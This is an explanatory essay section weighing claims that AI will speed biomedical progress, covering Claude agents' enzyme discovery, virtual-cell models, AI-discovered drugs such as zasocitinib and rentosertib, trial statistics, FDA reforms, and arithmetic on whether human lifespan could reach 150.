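In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery closer to the kind Amodei has in mind. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

Credit for the result is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them.

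Even if Anthropic deserves all the credit, the search matches only the first step in the history of CRISPR, which came decades before scientists turned it into a gene editor. Amodei thinks more intelligence would have shortened that wait, and this enzyme could become a small test of his view. Searching databases is about the best case for AI, because the data already exist and thousands of agents can divide them up.

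AI agents also need good tools. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* describes a test in which researchers asked several agents to fetch genetic sequences from a public virus database. The strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the researchers added a conventional retrieval program. That problem was easier to fix than a shortage of data would be.

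### Virtual cells

Researchers could get around slow experiments by running them on a computer. Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg have made this approach central to their philanthropy. In 2016 they set out to help scientists cure, prevent or manage all disease by the end of the century. That goal is easier to meet than curing all disease, since doctors can already manage some conditions, such as diabetes. In late 2025 they made Biohub, their network of research institutes, the focus of their giving, and said AI could help reach the goal much sooner.

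A virtual cell would have to predict how a real cell responds to a change. In the usual test, the model is given the activity of thousands of genes in a cell and has to predict how that activity changes when a researcher switches one gene on or off or adds a drug. To be useful, it must do this for changes and cell types that were not in its training data. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make roughly 200 million pairs, too many for any laboratory to test.

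In a 2025 Nature Methods paper, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well seven deep-learning models predict the effect of activating two genes at once. Five of the models had been pretrained on data from huge numbers of cells. The researchers compared them with a simple method that adds together the effects of activating each gene alone. If activating gene A raises a third gene's activity by two units (on a logarithmic scale) and activating gene B raises it by three, the simple method predicts a rise of five. All seven deep-learning models had larger errors than this method. None consistently beat a basic linear model, or even the average response in the training data, at predicting the effect of changing a single gene that had not been changed in that data.

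Deep learning may still work for this problem. In October 2025 a team at Shift Bioscience, a British company working on ageing, argued that common measures of error are badly suited to it. Most genes hardly react to any given change, so a model can score well by predicting almost no response. With better-calibrated measures, the team found that deep-learning models beat uninformative baselines such as the average response. That weakens the harshest reading of the Nature Methods result, though beating the average is a low standard for a model meant to serve as a virtual cell.

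Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, argues that biologists are learning what AI researchers already learned, that more computing power beats expert knowledge. That may be right, but models also need data to learn from. In the Nature Methods comparison, training on ordinary cell data helped little. Training on data from experiments that had changed genes helped more, and only laboratories can produce more of that data. Rodriques admires the current models but told Hard Fork that their name is overhyped and that a true simulation of a cell is very far away.

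### AI-discovered drugs in trials

Drugs are a harder test than findings or simulations because they have to work in people. As of mid-November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, but that could change within months.

The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an approved pill with the same target, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, against 14% for Sotyktu. The FDA should decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

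Zasocitinib looks like a very good drug, but it is debatable whether AI discovered it. Reuters attributed it to AI in the headline *Takeda’s AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025). Nimbus, which found the molecule and sold it to Takeda for $4 billion up front, used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. AIAIAI.FYI notes that even Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, would not call it the "first AI-approved drug", given that the compound dates from 2020. BioPharma Dive reported that Nimbus had worked on TYK2, the drug's target, for about a decade by the time of the sale. Approval would show that computers can help chemists design a better molecule for a known target, which few sceptics deny.

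Rentosertib has a much stronger claim to the label because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used generative AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal scarring of the lungs that existing drugs only slow. In the Phase 2a trial, published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Lung capacity, measured as the air a patient can forcefully breathe out, rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo.

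That result is exciting because lung capacity normally only declines in this disease. But only 18 patients took the top dose and 17 took a placebo, and the margins of error for the two groups overlapped. The first patient in a Phase 3 trial took the drug in September 2026. The trial will treat about 320 people for a year, and its main results are expected in October 2029, according to the registry. One of its lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well, so 2030 is more likely than 2029.

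Other candidates have failed. Recursion photographs huge numbers of cells and uses machine learning to find compounds that make diseased cells look healthy. It found REC-994 this way, as a drug for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. A Phase 2 trial with 62 patients found the drug safe and showed tentative signs of smaller lesions after a year at the highest dose. Those signs faded with longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Scannell's work on predictive validity suggests one explanation, which is that making cells look healthier may be a poor predictor of a drug's effect in a patient's brain. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes another failure, an AI-identified drug from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial.

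Isomorphic, the company Hassabis is relying on to speed up drug design, has made less progress in clinical trials. He first hoped to have a drug in trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the target to the end of 2026. A year's delay is ordinary for a drug company, but awkward for one that hopes to cut discovery to months.

### Success rates by phase

Supporters of AI drug discovery often cite a 2024 count by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, which covers trials up to the end of 2023. The table compares it with two sets of usual rates, one from the trade group BIO for 2011 to 2020 and the other from the FDA's general guide for patients.

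| Phase | AI-discovered drugs, 2024 count | Industry, 2011–2020 (BIO) | FDA's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% | about 70% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% | about 33% |
| Phase 3 | too few to judge | 58% | 25–30% |

The Phase 1 result is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on which usual rate you compare it with. With 24 drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, which is clearly better than BIO's figure but not clearly better than the FDA's. We can learn almost nothing from the Phase 2 result, since four successes in ten fit any true rate from about 12% to 74%.

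Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and AI is probably good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. If AI raised only the Phase 1 success rate, from 52% to 88%, the share of drugs entering Phase 1 that are eventually approved would rise from 7.9% to about 13%. That would be worth billions of dollars to the industry, but most drugs would still fail. Bilodeau's overview from July 2026 has much the same findings as the older count. AI drugs do better in Phase 1, but that advantage might not last in later trials.

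Every such count is less reliable because the label is loose. A drug can qualify because AI chose the target, designed the molecule or only helped predict how it would behave, and companies have good reasons to claim the label, which investors like. Transformer objected to people in Silicon Valley who cited a Moderna cancer vaccine as an AI discovery. The vaccine's developers had used ordinary machine learning, and the first trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If counts include drugs like that one, aimed at well-understood targets or made mostly by conventional means, a high success rate may be weak evidence of what AI contributed.

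### Does the record say anything about powerful AI?

Optimists reasonably reply that the drugs now in late trials came from AI that was primitive by today's standards, so their record doesn't show what much more capable systems will do. Nimbus, for example, identified zasocitinib in 2020. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* points out that once a drug enters trials, companies can still change the dose, the choice of patients and the design of the trial, but not the molecule.

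There is also direct evidence that newer models design better molecules. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that in August 2026 Claude designed small proteins that latch onto chosen targets, which is how many modern drugs work. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, and some of the best bound several times more tightly than any previously published design. This kind of work has typically taken protein engineers months per target.

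However, earlier drugs rarely failed because they bound too weakly. REC-994 failed because it didn't help patients enough, and a better-designed molecule aimed at the wrong biology would fail too. More capable AI will help with this only if it can also choose better targets, which requires evidence from people. Asimov Press describes the resulting loop, in which AI needs rich human data, especially from small early studies, to design good drugs, but those data come from trials. Rentosertib is more relevant here than zasocitinib because AI also chose its target, but it is only one drug with one small positive trial.

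If old drugs are little evidence of what powerful AI can do, as this reply holds, then zasocitinib's success can't support the optimists' forecast either. That forecast has to rest on the arguments for it and on what newer systems do in laboratories.

Evidence from patients will take years. Suppose a drug designed by today's best models enters Phase 1 at the start of 2028. At OpenAI's median of 8.3 years in clinical development, it would be approved in 2036. *Creating Novel Biotechs Focused on Population-Scale Diseases* (Rodriques, 2026) gives a median of 10.5 years from Phase 1 to approval, which would move the date to 2038. A good drug can move faster. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, it will have gone from a newly identified compound to an approved medicine in about seven years, with a known target, strong results and a buyer willing to pay $4 billion.

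## How fast treatments can be proved in people, and whether lifespan can double

Amodei's forecast depends on most drugs getting through trials much faster than zasocitinib did, and he thinks they will. He argues that most of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. He contrasts such drugs with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months and he thinks they could have cleared in about two. If a drug took about a year from start to finish, and each disease needed only a few attempts, five to ten years would be enough for a transformation.

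### What a better drug does to a trial

The statistics support him up to a point. A trial usually compares two groups of patients, or arms, one on the new drug and one on a placebo or an older treatment. Under a standard rule of thumb, each arm needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. (The rule assumes a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.) Raising d from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the number of patients needed in each arm from about 400 to 25.

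That rule applies to measurements such as blood pressure. Many trials instead count events, such as deaths or broken bones, and have to run until enough events have happened. To detect a drug that prevents a fifth of fractures, researchers need about 630 fractures, but about 65 are enough for a drug that prevents half. If 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year, a trial of the weaker drug needs about 12,000 people for three years. A trial of the stronger drug needs about 1,500 people over the same period, or 12,000 for less than five months. So a more effective drug can also shorten a trial, if it works quickly and the company still recruits many people.

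The COVID vaccines did this. Pfizer's trial enrolled more than 43,000 people, even though the vaccine turned out to be 95% effective. The trial had its main result within four months, after 170 participants had fallen ill. Cases accumulated that quickly because the virus was spreading so fast, which few diseases do. The first American clearance was for emergency use, and full approval came eight months later.

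Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, replied to Amodei in Asimov Press after he suggested in an interview that trials might take one year. She says he confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to find out whether it works. Her best example is osteoporosis, a bone-thinning disease. Its rat model, the kind of laboratory model Scannell wants, predicts human results so well that 83.7% of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with the usual 57.8%. But those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years. A typical trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

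Better drugs can sometimes shorten trials even before the operational and regulatory obstacles are gone, as the fracture arithmetic shows, so Teslo slightly overstates her case when she says they won't. But she is right about outcomes that take a fixed time to measure. A trial testing whether a cancer stays away for five years has to follow patients for five years, however good the drug is.

Safety testing also requires a minimum number of patients. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A trial with 25 people on the drug would probably miss a harm that affects one in 50. Dying patients might accept that risk, but healthy people taking a pill for decades to prevent Alzheimer's shouldn't.

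Slow trials also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. The FDA accepts quick surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half for solid tumours. Even if AI designed many more drugs, companies would probably still favour those they could test quickly, and treatments for ageing would be among the last developed.

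Jacob Trefethen, who hosts the podcast *Hard Drugs* with Saloni Dattani, is most hopeful about finding new uses for old drugs. AI could spot clues in papers and medical records, if privacy rules allow, and manufacturers already know how to make simple drugs cheaply. He and Dattani discuss xanomeline, which researchers tested against Alzheimer's in the 1990s. It reduced hallucinations but caused vomiting and stomach pain, so they shelved it. Others later added a second drug that blocks its effects outside the brain, and regulators approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024. More intelligence could plausibly have saved years there. Trefethen worries more about whether complicated treatments such as gene editing will reach everyone who needs them. He says many drug developers see toxicity, trial costs, manufacturing and health systems as the main obstacles, and AI that is good at discovery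 doesn't remove the last three.

### Changing the rules

By June 2026 Amodei was no longer relying on good drugs alone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned that AI would "jam or overload" a regulatory system in which a typical drug spends seven to eight years. He asked regulators to decide now what proof they would need before accepting AI methods in place of slow experiments, including:

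- **Simulation** of how the body handles a drug, how toxic it is and what dose to give, which could replace some animal tests and reduce the number of doses a trial has to compare.
- **Synthetic control arms**, which use data on other patients in place of some or all of the placebo group. A trial could then recruit up to half as many people, but if the earlier patients were sicker, the drug will look better than it is.
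- **Surrogate endpoints**, which he considers particularly important for ageing and for diseases that destroy brain cells.

Only surrogate endpoints shorten the wait for a long-term outcome.

Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, also want the FDA to modernise. But in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, they warn that companies will push for smaller trials, or none, and may hide weak evidence behind sophisticated mathematics. They suggest that regulators ask what uncertainty each study is meant to resolve. Laboratory analysis can often resolve it for a near-copy of an existing biological drug, but they think the first drug against an unproven Alzheimer's target needs a trial in patients. This test is sensible, but it makes the ten-year forecast harder to meet, because many of the cures Amodei predicts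 would be the first drugs against unproven targets.

The FDA has already loosened several rules, partly because early trials have been moving to China and other countries. In February 2026, then-commissioner Martin Makary and a senior colleague announced that approval would normally require one main trial, backed by other evidence, instead of two. The change is smaller than it sounds, because more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one such trial, according to BioPharma Dive. And when companies would have run two trials at the same time, dropping one saves more money than time. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that a single study had been the most common basis for approval since 2017, and worried about the strength of the evidence.

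In June the government launched Operation TrialBlazer, a set of reforms aimed mostly at early trials. The FDA clarified for companies which manufacturing data they can leave until later, and it says this could save them 6 to 12 months before the first human trial. It also published draft advice on choosing the first human dose with mathematical models, which is close to what Amodei asked for. In September the FDA launched a pilot programme that pairs companies with research institutions to reach human trials sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). AstraZeneca and Amgen are also testing ways to send trial data to the FDA in real time. Schell, in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, notes that nobody has yet shown that this shortens development.

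The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the FDA may accept control groups from outside the trial when a disease is severe, rare or lacks good treatments. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a separate framework that the agency has proposed for therapies tailored to individual patients. These changes could matter a great deal for genetic disease, but less for heart disease or common cancers, where patients are easy to find and older drugs already work fairly well.

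The FDA has moved least on surrogate endpoints, though wider use of them would save the most time. It has accepted them for some drugs since 1992 through accelerated approval, which requires a confirmatory trial. But in the June draft, the FDA still prefers outcomes that matter directly to patients, and Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that a company may need a larger or longer trial just to show safety. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *It’s Official* expected the FDA to keep asking for a second trial when the first relies on a short-term surrogate.

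### Why surrogate endpoints are hard to validate

There are good reasons for caution. In the late 1980s, a large American trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors were already prescribing them because patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on placebo.

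A marker that predicts who will die may therefore be a poor guide to whether a treatment saves lives. To find out, researchers need trials, preferably of several drugs, that recorded both the marker and the eventual outcome. The problem is circular for AI, as it is in drug design. AI could help validate biomarkers that would make trials faster, as Transformer notes, but only with data from trials run at the current speed.

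Surrogate measures are easiest to validate where companies have already finished the slow trials. Researchers took 12 years to get bone density qualified as a surrogate for fractures, and Teslo blames the delay more on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process than on the science. AI could do much of the analysis quickly if companies shared their trial records. There are no such records for ageing, or for a disease that no drug has ever slowed.

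### The case for 150

Amodei thinks doubling the human lifespan to 150 would be "on trend" for a compressed 21st century, because life expectancy, the average age at death implied by current death rates, rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th. He adds that some drugs lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25% to 50% and that some turtles live 200 years, so people are clearly not at a theoretical limit. He guesses that researchers mainly lack a reliable biomarker of ageing, which would let them run quick trials. Once people live to 150, he suggests, later advances might keep them alive for as long as they like. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) explored the same idea 20 years earlier.

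The historical trend is the weakest part of Amodei's argument that lifespan could double. Life expectancy rose by 35 years in a century, from about 40 to 75, and another 35 years would bring it to 110. Amodei gets to 150 by assuming that it doubles again, and he gives no biological reason why it should.

The earlier gains also came largely from preventing early deaths. Suppose a quarter of children die at age one and everyone else lives to 65, so life expectancy is 49. If all the children lived to 65 too, life expectancy would rise to 65, although no adult would live longer than before. A country can make that gain only once. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, expect slower gains for people born between 1939 and 2000, and link more than half of the slowdown to trends in deaths before age five.

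Further gains have to come from preventing deaths among older people. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age. If medicine halved the rate at every age, an 80-year-old would face the risk that a 72-year-old faces now, and people would live about eight years longer. Each halving adds another eight years, so cutting death rates by a factor of k adds about 8 × log₂(k) years.

| Cut in death rates at every adult age | Years of life added |
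|---|---|
| One fifth (about what curing all cancer would do) | 3 |
| Half | 8 |
| Nine tenths | 27 |
| 99% | 53 |
| 99.8% (a 430-fold cut) | 70 |

Curing most diseases is therefore very different from doubling lifespan. If medicine prevented nine out of ten deaths at every age, life expectancy would rise from about 80 to 107, still more than 40 years short of Amodei's figure.

S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 Nature Aging paper, which called radical life extension this century implausible. They looked at death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the longest-lived countries. Gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990. On average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born now would reach 100, and even in Hong Kong the figures were only 12.8% and 4.4%. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*,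 a lifespan.io article, they calculated that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut in death rates, and raising men's from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut. The eight-year rule gives about 8% for either, so it may understate the cuts needed. Olshansky's team thought a life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

Biologists who study ageing mostly accept these numbers but object to the word "implausible". Olshansky and his colleagues also say their limits "are not brick walls". Steven Austad of the University of Alabama at Birmingham bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would live to 150. He called the paper compelling about the recent past but said it "changes nothing about our bet", because both men had always agreed that reaching 150 would take a breakthrough against ageing itself. Aubrey de Grey,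 who runs a foundation devoted to such breakthroughs, complained that the paper gave no reason to think them implausible. William Mair of Harvard told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), that nobody had tried to slow ageing during the years the paper covers, so its data can't show whether that is possible.

Slowing ageing could extend life far more than curing one disease after another. Suppose half of all people now live past 84. If death rates from age 30 onwards doubled every 23 years instead of every eight, half would live past about 150. That would require slowing ageing to roughly a third of its present speed, which nobody has come close to doing in people. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, notes that restricted diets, the drug rapamycin and genetic changes all extend maximum lifespan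 in animals. But even if the best of Amodei's rat drugs worked as well in people, it would raise life expectancy by 50%, from 80 to 120.

### Making old cells younger

A more ambitious approach is to try to reverse ageing. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi showed that four genes can turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Partial reprogramming briefly switches on some of these genes to try to make a cell younger without changing its type. It has extended the remaining lives of old animals, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay in favour of such research. If the process goes too far, cells lose their identity and can form tumours. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a specialist in cancer cell biology, expresses doubt that anyone can reprogram a whole body without serious side effects.

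In January 2026 the FDA cleared Life Biosciences, a Boston company, to begin the first human trial. The trial mainly tests whether it is safe to use three of the four genes to treat people with glaucoma or another form of optic nerve damage. Success would greatly help people who are losing their sight, but the eye is a small, enclosed organ, and the trial can't show whether the method makes anyone live longer.

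OpenAI has worked on the same genes with Retro Biosciences, a longevity company that Altman funded with $180 million. OpenAI trained a small model on biological data and used it to redesign two of the proteins that Yamanaka's genes produce. In August 2025 the two companies reported that the new versions raised stem-cell markers in laboratory cultures more than 50 times as much as the originals did. This is good evidence that AI can improve the tools, but much weaker evidence about ageing, since the markers mainly show how well adult cells are turning into stem cells.

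### What could count as proof

The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, lived to 122. Someone that age today would need another 28 years to reach 150, so nobody will reach it within a decade. Any evidence for Amodei's claim by then would have to come from biomarkers or death rates.

The best-known biomarkers, epigenetic clocks, estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. Amodei wants a biomarker that is "non-Goodhart-able", meaning that a treatment can't improve the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Reprogramming resets many of the marks these clocks use, so a patient's score could improve while their body aged as before. Researchers could rule that out by checking the clock against a treatment known to lengthen human life, but no treatment aimed at ageing has been shown to do that.

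Death rates are a practical measure of whether a treatment works. About 3% of 75-year-olds die each year. If a treatment halved that rate, a trial with 1,500 people could detect the effect in about two years. If a treatment only slowed ageing from then on, so that the death rate doubled every 23 years, the effect would be harder to detect because both arms would start with the same risk. That trial would need about 9,000 people for five years, which is still smaller than a typical osteoporosis trial. Either trial could finish within Amodei's window if the treatment were ready early enough. Doctors would then know that ageing had slowed for a few years in people in their late seventies, but the effect would need to last another 70 years for those people to reach 150.
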